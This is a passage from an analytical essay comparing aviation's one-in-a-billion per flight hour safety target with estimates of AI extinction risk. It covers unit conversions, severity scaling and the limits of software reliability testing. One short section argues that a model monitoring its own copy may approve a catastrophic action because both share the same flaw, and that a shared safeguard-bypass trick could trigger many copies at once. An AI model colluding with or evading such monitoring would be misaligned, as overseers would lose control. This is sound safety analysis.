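The misreading matters because they define risk tolerance as the *aggregate* risk that society will accept from AI. A better aviation figure for this is the whole-aircraft budget of about 10^-7 per flight hour. The correction doesn't affect their argument that regulators should set the tolerance, because that argument depends on who chose the limit, not on how strict it is.

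Other writers make smaller mistakes. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on testing image-recognition systems, correctly separates the target of 10^-7 for the aircraft from the stricter 10^-9, but applies the latter to "each key component" instead of each failure condition. Levy and Perl, who want a public authority to choose the number, credit the limit to ARP4754, an industry standard, although it comes from regulators' guidance. Writers closer to aviation tend to be more careful. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), for example, describes the limits as applying to the average probability of each failure condition, according to its severity.

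Some of the citations are also out of date. The FAA replaced its 1988 circular in August 2024. Koessler and colleagues cited the 1988 version while it was still in force, but Campos and colleagues cited it in 2025 and Ziosi and colleagues in 2026. The FAA kept the one-in-a-billion figure but changed the definition that all three papers quote. Navaie cites the current circular. Zamalloa-Chion gives the circular's number without a revision letter, which strictly means the 1982 version, but includes a table with the "hazardous" class, which American guidance lacked until 2024.

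Elsewhere, Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2024 FAA text for the safety goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. That goal is stricter than the ban on single failures in section 25.1309, which does not cover a failure that kills only one person.

### The comparison reaches a mass audience

In September 2026, a looser version of the comparison spread well beyond specialists. In a post that drew over 110 million views, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

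Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, listed that estimate with others. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

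Campaigners use the same image. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, an undated campaign page, asks whether readers would join a test flight that engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing. The 14% is the average probability AI researchers gave to "very bad outcomes", such as extinction, once somebody builds a superintelligent AI.

Neither version mentions the 10^-9 target or needs it, since anyone can see that a 10% chance of a crash is too high without knowing what the FAA allows. The Boeing example is unclear about what the risk applies to, because the passenger is about to board one flight while the one-in-ten chance concerns a whole generation of aircraft. Hubinger's estimate is closer to the risk for a generation of aircraft, because it covers a decade of AI development rather than a single use of a model.

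### Do other industries have explicit limits?

Koessler and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues cite the target as evidence that safety regulators set numerical limits on risk. Their argument would work equally well if the target were one in a hundred million, or with a limit that regulators apply in another industry. *Affirmative safety* (2024) makes the same argument with figures from nuclear power and from an international electrotechnical standard, which classes a failure as "incredible" if its chance is below one in ten million a year. *Safety Cases* (2024) does not use the number, but it reproduces a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. It uses the matrix to argue that regulators should set lower probability limits for worse outcomes, with a much lower limit for total human disempowerment.

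The argument is sound if it claims only that several dangerous industries have numerical limits, because not all of them do. Some of the best evidence that others don't comes from people who want stricter rules for AI. Behrens and Özcan report that Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers than on requiring operators to reduce risk as far as practicable. Drug regulators in Denmark and Japan weigh each medicine's benefits against its risks.

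*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them, and that inspectors want measurements and test results instead. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also surveys other industries, including aviation, and finds "no one-size-fits-all approach".

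The AI industry lacks a kind of risk limit that many, but not all, comparable industries have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no developer it assessed expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability.

### Do public authorities set the limits?

Campos and colleagues and Behrens and Özcan make this argument, which depends on the target having been set by the FAA rather than by a manufacturer such as Boeing. It would be just as strong if the FAA had chosen one in a million. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) makes the same argument using nuclear power, where regulators' limits let "a publicly accountable body" define acceptable risk in a way that outsiders can understand. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also uses the example of nuclear energy, and argues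 that nobody can judge whether AI is safe enough until society has decided what risk it will accept in return for the benefits.

Aviation supports part of this, since public authorities chose the 10^-9 target and manufacturers can't loosen it themselves. It is a poorer example of the democratic process that Campos and colleagues have in mind, because British officials based the figure on past accidents rather than on the risk the public would accept. Koessler and colleagues point to a closer precedent in American nuclear regulation, where officials consulted the public on safety goals in the early 1980s.

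Levy and Perl give a practical reason to separate deciding how much failure to accept, which is a value judgement, from measuring how often a system fails, which is a technical task. A company that does both can adjust the acceptable limit to suit its measurements. Aviation fits this division well because manufacturers calculate the probabilities of failure but do not choose the limit.

### Are AI's estimated risks far above the limits?

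Here numbers do matter. The table sets some of the limits that Zamalloa-Chion and the MIRI essay use beside estimates of extinction risk.

| What the number describes | Probability | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition on an airliner (limit) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A flight hour |
| Igniting the atmosphere with a nuclear bomb (Arthur Compton's personal limit) | 3 in 1,000,000 | A single event |
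| A death from one hazard at a well-run US refinery (highest risk routinely accepted) | About 1 in 10,000 | A year |
| Loss of a NASA crew (limit) | 1 in 270 | A mission |
| Collapse of the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper (judged unacceptable) | 1 in 16 | A year |
| Human extinction from AI (median in a 2023 survey of experts) | 5% to 10% | The whole field, with no fixed period |
| Human extinction (Hubinger's estimate) | Over 10% | A decade |

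Replacing the aviation figure with the whole-aircraft budget of one in ten million would not change the overall impression, since that number is also tiny beside 10%. The right-hand column is a bigger problem because a limit per hour and an estimate for a decade are not directly comparable. The MIRI essay acknowledges a similar mismatch between its extinction estimate, which covers an entire field, and industrial limits, which usually apply to one hazard at one site for a year.

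For that reason, Compton's limit may be the best comparison in the table. Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, also faced a single event that might have killed everyone, and decided he would leave the project if the chance of that was above three in a million. The low end of the survey's range is more than 10,000 times higher. But this was one scientist's personal limit, and the physicists could check the danger by calculation because they understood the relevant physical laws.

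Nobody can yet do that for AI, so the estimates differ in kind from those in an aircraft's safety assessment. An extinction estimate reflects how persuaded someone is by arguments about what very capable AI would do. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can mean enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Aircraft manufacturers have to make cautious assumptions when their data are poor. The MIRI essay applies the same principle to AI, arguing that mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they cannot guarantee to the required level of confidence. On this view, a developer who cannot rule out a 10% risk has a problem even if the true figure is much lower. Uncertainty about the AI risk estimate therefore weakens the ratio between it and the aviation target more than it weakens this conclusion.

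The benefits of AI are harder to dismiss, because people accept more risk when they expect more in return, as astronauts do. The MIRI essay concedes that its comparison leaves out the benefits of AI that works as intended. Zamalloa-Chion answers that humanity has no reason to gamble, because it faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. Readers who expect AI to prevent a great many deaths may reject that premise, and an aviation limit can't settle the disagreement.

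### Should AI have to meet the same standard?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, expect that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, which have to pass exceptionally rigorous safety certification. They argue that these AI systems should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should be responsible for proving that they do. They don't use an aviation number in this argument, and they propose mathematical guarantees about an AI system's effects.

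*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expresses a similar hope for numerical assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It also says that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier systems will behave.

Navaie objects to using the 10^-9 figure as a target, calling it "a motivating analogy, not… a computational target for alignment". Navaie argues that AI alignment lacks three things that make such a limit meaningful: a long record of comparable failures from which to take base rates, a well-defined list of ways to fail, and assurance that a system's behaviour will stay stable over time. Touzet and colleagues make the related point that AI models do not consist of components that engineers can evaluate independently, so a fault tree would have no separate failure probabilities to multiply together.

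Navaie would keep the more general aviation principle that a safety claim should require stronger evidence as the possible harm gets more severe and harder to reverse. Aviation already applies this principle to software through development assurance.

Zamalloa-Chion, who put the figure in a table to show how much risk people tolerate from AI, has a similar worry about making it a rule. The post ends with a list of things the author does not want, including "regulation asking for fake low probabilities".

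## Can a limit per flight hour be turned into a limit for AI?

The 10^-9 target limits the rate of one failure condition per hour of flight on one aircraft. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for human extinction is a total, covering a decade and every way in which everyone might die. The two numbers are in different units, so dividing 10% by one in a billion does not show that the AI risk is a hundred million times too high.

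Converting a limit per flight hour into a limit for AI takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Deciding what counts as the aircraft is harder, because AI has several candidates and the resulting limits differ greatly.

### Ten per cent a decade as an hourly rate

A decade has about 87,600 hours. As an illustration, take the 10% at face value and suppose that the risk is the same in every hour. The hourly rate that leaves a 90% chance of getting through the decade is:

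-ln(0.9) ÷ 87,600 = 1.2 x 10^-6 per hour

That is about 1,200 times the 10^-9 target. The rest of the hundred-million-fold difference, a factor of about 83,000, came from comparing a risk per decade with a risk per hour.

Even 1,200 is too high, because the estimate covers every route to extinction while the target covers a single failure condition. The British budget of 10^-7 for all catastrophic system failures on an aircraft is a closer match, and the AI rate is about 12 times that. But the budget excludes pilots' mistakes and sabotage, while the AI estimate presumably includes recklessness and misuse. The rate of severe aviation accidents from all causes is the most similar in scope. The British took it to be about 10^-6 when they certified Concorde, which makes the AI rate only 1.2 times as high.

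An airliner that flew continuously for ten years at that accident rate would have about an 8% chance of a severe accident. Anyone who cites aviation to show that AI is far outside the norms of other industries has to explain what is wrong with this conversion.

Spreading the risk evenly over the decade is a weak point, because AI systems are becoming more capable and someone who puts the risk at 10% for the decade may expect most of it in the later years. If all of it fell in the last year, the rate during that year would be 1.2 x 10^-5 per hour, ten times the rate under an even spread. The FAA rejects this kind of averaging for failures that matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing.

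A limit for each failure condition also requires a list of failure conditions, and AI has no agreed list. Koessler and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, a limit should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers. US rocket launch regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which left the total about the same. A single limit on the total is more workable for AI, so the whole-aircraft figures are better starting points than 10^-9.

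### What counts as the aircraft?

The hourly conversion treats the entire AI field as a single aircraft flying continuously, but aviation's limit applies to each aircraft, and thousands fly at once. On a system safety mailing list in August 2024, Derek Jones assumed that the world has 25,000 commercial aircraft, each flying five hours a day. If all of them had one failure condition at exactly 10^-9 per hour, he calculated, it would occur about once in 22 years. Steve Tockey replied that a busy Boeing 737 can spend 14 hours a day in use, and put the interval at 6 to 10 years.

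On Jones's assumptions, there is about a 37% chance that that one condition will occur somewhere in the world within a decade. This is well above Hubinger's 10%, but few people would call the aviation target reckless, because the 37% is a chance of losing one aircraft.

Copies of an AI model look like the natural counterpart to aircraft in a fleet. Suppose that a regulator allowed each copy one catastrophe per billion hours, and that a million copies ran all year:

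1,000,000 copies x 8,760 hours x 10^-9 = about 9 expected catastrophes a year

If "catastrophe" meant extinction, it could happen only once. A 10% risk of extinction per decade, divided among a million copies of an AI, is 1.2 x 10^-12 per copy-hour, about 830 times below the aviation target of 10^-9. An industry with a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years could therefore meet that target if it were applied per copy-hour.

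The table converts the same 10% into several exposure units, which are the things a risk is counted over. The numbers of releases, models and copies are invented for illustration.

| Exposure unit | Assumption | 10% per decade becomes | Compared with one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive event | All the risk comes from a single event | 1 in 10 per event | 100,000,000 times higher |
| Release decision | 200 equally risky releases in the decade | 1 in 1,900 per release | 530,000 times higher |
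| Calendar hour | The whole field counts as one aircraft | 1.2 x 10^-6 per hour | 1,200 times higher |
| Model-hour | 50 models in service at any time | 2.4 x 10^-8 per hour | 24 times higher |
| Copy-hour | A million copies running at any time | 1.2 x 10^-12 per hour | 830 times lower |

In the top two rows, the target means a one-in-a-billion chance per event, much as the FAA applies it per flight to failures during landing.

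The hundred million in the top row is therefore not always a mistake. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that make sense per year, such as an asteroid strike, from those that belong to a one-time event, such as the invention of a technology. The 14% that PauseAI quotes is the second kind, since it assumes that somebody has built superintelligent AI. It can't be converted to an hourly rate because nobody has said how long the danger would last. If all the risk comes from a single launch, comparing 14% with one in a billion per launch is at least consistent, although aviation regulators never meant their number for that.

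### Hours, models and releases

An hour of flight is a reasonable measure of exposure partly because it tracks distance travelled, which is the benefit passengers get for the risk. A copy-hour of AI is much easier to manipulate. A developer could split the same work among twice as many copies running at half the speed, which would halve the risk per copy-hour without making anyone safer.

A limit per copy would also have to account for the number of copies. American regulators do something similar with medical devices. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they consider the total number of patients exposed as well as the likelihood that a device malfunctions and harms someone.

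Counting by model and year avoids the problem of copies and resembles nuclear regulation, which counts risk per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but warn that a terrorist could take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so the harm would fall outside the period. Campos and colleagues also want limits per unit of time, and give the example of a 10% limit on the chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 12,000 times the aviation target per hour. The 10% limit was only an example, and for a much lesser harm than extinction, but it shows how different a limit can look when converted to different units.

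One reason to set a limit per release decision is that, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, much of the risk could come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't take the model back or control how many hours people run it, so the decision to publish is the last chance to enforce a limit.

Small risks per release add up. If each release carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, 100 releases would carry a combined risk of about 9.5%. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a LessWrong post, compares repeated gambles of this kind to playing Russian roulette 100 times for $1 million a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving every round is about 1 in 80 million, so raising the prize to $1 billion would make little difference.

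Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now assess marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. If a company uses its previous model as the baseline, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues see another danger in including competitors' expected models in the baseline, because each company could then act recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

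A regulator could set a total limit first and divide it among releases, as the British did for aircraft. With a total of one in a million per year and 50 releases a year, the limit for each release would be one in 50 million. This would have the same weakness as the British method. If companies then made 500 releases a year and the regulator didn't change the limit per release, the permitted total would grow tenfold.

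### Identical copies can fail together

The copy-hour example gives nine expected catastrophes in the year whether or not the copies fail independently, but the chance of having at least one depends on whether they do. If a million copies fail independently, at least one catastrophe within the year is almost certain. If they can only fail all together, the chance of any catastrophe is about 1 in 114,000, but it would involve a million copies failing in the same hour.

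Copies of a model are probably closer to the second case than aircraft are. They share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them. Copies get different instructions and tools, so they don't all act identically, but a widely shared trick for getting around safeguards could trigger the same flaw in many of them at once.

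Aircraft of one type can share a design mistake too, so they differ from AI copies mainly in timing. Aircraft with the same fault usually meet the conditions that trigger it on different days, so authorities have a chance to ground the rest after the first crash. AI copies that work quickly and exchange messages might fail too close together for anyone to stop the rest.

Using one copy of an AI model to monitor another has the same weakness as two flight-control channels with a common fault. The flaw that leads the first copy to attempt something catastrophic may also lead the second to approve it, and adding more copies would not help.

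The right unit for the limit depends on what makes the risk grow. If individual AI agents make independent mistakes, doubling their use roughly doubles the number of accidents, so a limit per copy-hour (one copy running for one hour) is suitable. If all copies share a flaw, a limit per model is better, because adding copies mainly affects how much damage they do when the flaw appears.

### How much stricter should the limit be for extinction?

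None of these conversions has yet accounted for severity. Aviation's highest class, catastrophic, starts at two deaths, so the same limit applies to a failure that kills two people and one that destroys a full airliner. The scale can stop there because the harm is confined to the people on the aircraft and those beneath it. The electrotechnical standard that *Affirmative safety* cites likewise puts all accidents with multiple deaths in its top class.

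In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would do far more harm than wrongly investigating one, so the burden of proof lies with those who want to dismiss it. Criminal courts similarly put a heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm.

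Price first considers the Space Shuttle as a benchmark for acceptable risk. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the real risk near 1 in 100. But a shuttle carried only seven people, so Price turns to a safer benchmark, commercial aviation. It has roughly 100,000 flights a day, and Price assumes three serious accidents a year, which gives about one per 10 million flights. Price offers this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species.

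Price does not say what the AI equivalent of a flight is, so the bound has no clear unit. The comparison with the Shuttle suggests that the unit is the launch of a system, in which case a 10% risk would be a million times too high. The bound also does not follow from the slogan, which concerns when to take a risk seriously. A risk can deserve serious investigation without being high enough to justify a ban. Price makes a much better case for paying attention to small probabilities of extinction than for a limit of one in 10 million.

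Some regulators put numbers on the principle with frequency-fatality curves, which plot the highest tolerable frequency of accidents against the number of deaths per accident. The tolerable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. If it falls in exact proportion, the limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people is ten times stricter than the limit for those that kill 100.

Regulators disagree about how often an accident of a given size is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10^-6 per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 10^-11 per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Human extinction would mean about eight billion deaths, or eight million times as many. As an illustration, lowering those limits in proportion would give a limit for extinction between about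 10^-13 and 10^-18 per year, but the limits were not designed for accidents anywhere near that large.

Regulators don't always enforce such limits either. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for major hazard sites from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes a principle that safety decisions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because of how many people might die together.

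In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent worked out a limit for extinction risk long before the current AI debate. Kent was writing about fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might produce exotic matter that would consume the Earth. British radiation policy did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Kent scaled that limit in proportion to a world population of six billion, which gives about 10^-15 per year. Counting the future generations who would never live, Kent suggests 10^-22. Kent thinks even the proportional limit may be lenient, because people are usually willing to pay extra to avoid very large losses.

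Some defenders of the collider confused their units. They calculated that the risk over its ten-year life was below 2 x 10^-8, and concluded it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent points out that over such a period the bound would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth. Even over ten years, the bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths.

The same scaling can start from aviation's 10^-9 target. If that target protects 200 people on an airliner, the world's eight billion people are 40 million times as many, so a proportional limit for extinction would be 2.5 x 10^-17 per hour. The hourly AI rate is about 50 billion times that limit, compared with the gap of a hundred million that came from mixing units. Starting from Concorde's all-cause accident rate instead still gives a gap of about 50 million.

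Stuart Russell uses a much gentler scale. In the press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. This makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown. Russell concludes that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies an AI risk of about 0.1% per year. Hubinger's estimate works out at about 1% per year, which would make that ratio ten times larger. Russell's "one in a billion" is also per year, so it is nearly 9,000 times stricter than a limit of one in a billion per hour.

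Russell's stricter figure happens to match the threshold in what Kent calls the "asteroid test". Under this test, a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10^-9 per year. Kent reports that people involved in collider policy discussed the test, but doubts that an existing danger can justify adding a new one. For example, few people would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes.

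These proposed limits on extinction risk run from 10^-8 to 10^-22 per year. The choice among them would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding when AI is safe enough, but a risk of 1% a year exceeds all of them.

### Where the gap survives

As the table shows, a 10% risk does not exceed industrial limits when it is converted to a rate per copy-hour with no adjustment for severity. Supporters of the comparison can therefore say that 10% exceeds those limits on any reasonable conversion only if they exclude this one. Measures that don't depend on the choice of unit would be a better test.

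One possible measure is each person's risk of death per year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1 in 95 per year. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit individual risk to one in a million per year, about 10,000 times lower. Someone who flies 100 hours a year at Concorde's assumed accident rate has a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year, roughly 100 times lower than the extinction risk. The hourly conversion went wrong because the 1960s passenger was exposed only while flying, whereas everyone is exposed to AI for all 8,760 hours of the year.

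The other measure is expected deaths. By Jones's figures, the world's airliners fly about 46 million hours a year. If each carried 200 people, and one crashed with no survivors every million hours, about 9,000 people would die each year. A 1% annual chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths a year, about 9,000 times as many. The gap is this large even though the comparison uses the loosest aviation benchmark and the whole world's flying.

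On both measures, the extinction estimate would have to fall to around 1 in 100,000 per decade before the gap closed, counting individual risk against the one-in-a-million limit. People can therefore think Hubinger far too pessimistic and still find AI well outside these limits. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% per decade is still 100 times over. (Whether anybody can estimate such a risk reliably is a separate matter.)

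The gap is much smaller for a single product. The British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per year applies to each plant separately. If 50 AI models shared the 10% risk equally, each would expose everyone to a risk of about 2 in 10,000 per year, twice that limit. A developer could argue that its own model nearly complied even though the industry as a whole was far from complying. Nuclear regulators can set limits per plant partly because each plant mainly endangers the people nearby, but all 50 models would endanger the same eight billion people.

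The result also depends on "doom" meaning death. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who give such estimates mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Frequency-fatality curves and expected deaths cannot capture the harm of an outcome in which people survive but no longer govern themselves. Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which would at least separate these outcomes.

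Benefits could justify a looser limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators adapted an aviation figure to shipping based on economic benefit instead of hours. The regulators calculated the economic value aviation produces per death, using company revenues as a measure, and applied that ratio to shipping. This method would be hard to apply to AI because revenue misses much of the value of scientific advances.

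It would also not easily account for the one benefit on the same scale as the harm, a reduction in other extinction risks. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* otherwise argues against such gambles, but accepts that a risk of extinction can be worth taking if it reduces other extinction risks. On that view, the relevant number is the change in humanity's total risk, so an AI project that added 1% while removing 2% would be worth having even though it broke every limit discussed here.

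## Can a failure rate that low be measured for software or a neural network?

No test of practical length can show directly that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. For hardware, aircraft makers instead combine the measured failure rates of individual parts. Navaie and Touzet and colleagues object that AI has no such parts, so the aviation figure depends on data that AI developers can't collect. The objection is strong, but it also applies to ordinary software, and aviation regulators have had to deal with it since airliners began to rely on computers.

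### How long would a test take?

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-9 per hour needs a failure-free run so long that any worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it. The chance of surviving T hours at a rate of 10^-9 is e^(-T x 10^-9), so:

e^(-T x 10^-9) = 0.05, which gives T = -ln(0.05) x 10^9 = about 3 x 10^9 hours

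Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The system must also meet the same situations in testing as in service, and in the same proportions.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait.

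| Failure rate to show with 95% confidence | One machine | 1,000 copies | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 per hour | 34 years | 12 days | 18 minutes |
| 10^-7 per hour | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10^-9 per hour | 340,000 years | 340 years | 4 months |

A large AI developer could accumulate the hours because it could run a million copies of a model, whereas nobody could realistically fly a million copies of an aircraft. But it would probably have to release the model to do so, and the test is supposed to inform that decision. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure and that each copy provides separate evidence, which isn't true if the copies all do much the same work. Nor could anyone learn from the first failure if it caused human extinction.

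In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not feasibly measure failure rates as low as those required of flight-control software. They accepted that software does not wear out and that its answer to a given input is either right or wrong. But because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, failures still occur at random times, so a failure rate still makes sense. They used the example of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the aviation target of one in a billion per flight hour. A single copy of such software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

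Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could extrapolate from debugging results. The failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and a curve fitted to the early results predicts how many more they must remove to reach the target. Using data on six programs from an earlier experiment, they calculated that finding the last of those bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

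They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives an input only once a month and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, they could expect to reach the first failure in 16 days. Testing at that speed saves no time for flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it might for a simple safety device that rarely has to act.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing. The assessor would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds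 on another billion.

Longer debugging has diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

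Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether people could trust the simulator and the program that marks each answer right or wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5. They thought the limit depended on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

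### Why separately written versions do not help enough

Redundancy allows hardware to reach a failure rate of one in a billion, so engineers have tried it with software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the result that most versions agree on.

Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each wrong once in a million executions. If the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours, which is a million times more often.

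John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separate teams would still make related mistakes because some inputs are hard for everybody. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Strigini also note that in experiments several versions are more reliable than one, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would imply.

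For more reliable programs, testers can't check the assumption that versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that shared mistakes make two fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they assumed independence, they would rate the system more than 300 times safer than it is. AI developers who monitor a model with a different one instead of a copy face the same problem if both were trained on much the same data.

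### What can earlier evidence add?

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully its developers worked. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a cautious way to use such knowledge. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident a system meets its engineering goal. They then use the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

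Applied to the aviation figure, their formula implies that an assessor who is already 90% confident that a system is far better than 10^-9 per hour needs about 750 million failure-free hours to become 95% confident that it meets the limit. That is a quarter of the three billion hours needed without prior evidence, but it would still take one machine 85,000 years. To reach 95% confidence after a feasible test of 10,000 hours, the assessor would have to be almost exactly 95% confident at the start.

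A good track record is not enough to justify such confidence either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n previous projects. An assessor who began with no opinion of the method should put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes out of ten.

A more promising approach is to claim that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and so will never fail dangerously however long it runs. According to *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013), 90% confidence that it has no such faults would by itself satisfy the FAA's qualitative requirement that a catastrophic failure is not anticipated in the life of the fleet.

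They doubt the public would accept a 90% chance of fault-free software alone, because in the other 10% of cases the software might fail on one flight in 100. But a fairly modest period of safe operation helps a great deal. If the software starts with a 50% chance of being free of faults and a fleet uses it for a year without failure, the chance of another safe year is above 80% even on the worst assumptions. If it starts with a 90% chance, the figure is above 95%.

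Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that this is how approval of aircraft software really works, whether or not regulators think of it that way. If p is the probability that the software has no faults, and f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, then:

chance of n flights without failure = p + (1 - p) x (1 - f)^n

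Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. About 1,000 test flights provide little evidence about the hundreds of millions of flights that a successful aircraft type may make. They may be enough to justify operating a small fleet for the first six months, and that fleet's record then supports operating a larger one for the next six.

This theory would explain why DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at the most critical level and 26 at level D, since the additional checks make people more confident that there are no faults. Rushby and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and proposed to ask certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail. If they are right, nobody demonstrates a failure rate of 10^-9 for software before it carries passengers, and its early flights provide part of the evidence.

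Aviation authorities have been fairly open about the limits of software verification. Littlewood and Strigini quote a draft of the software standard DO-178B, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority approved the Airbus A320, which depends on computers for its flight controls. *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitting afterwards that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

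### Machine learning on aircraft

The argument from absence of faults is much weaker for neural networks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that driving software built on machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults, because it applies imperfect methods to a complex task. If a network misreads one image in 10,000, assessors already know it has faults, so they have to go back to measuring how often it fails.

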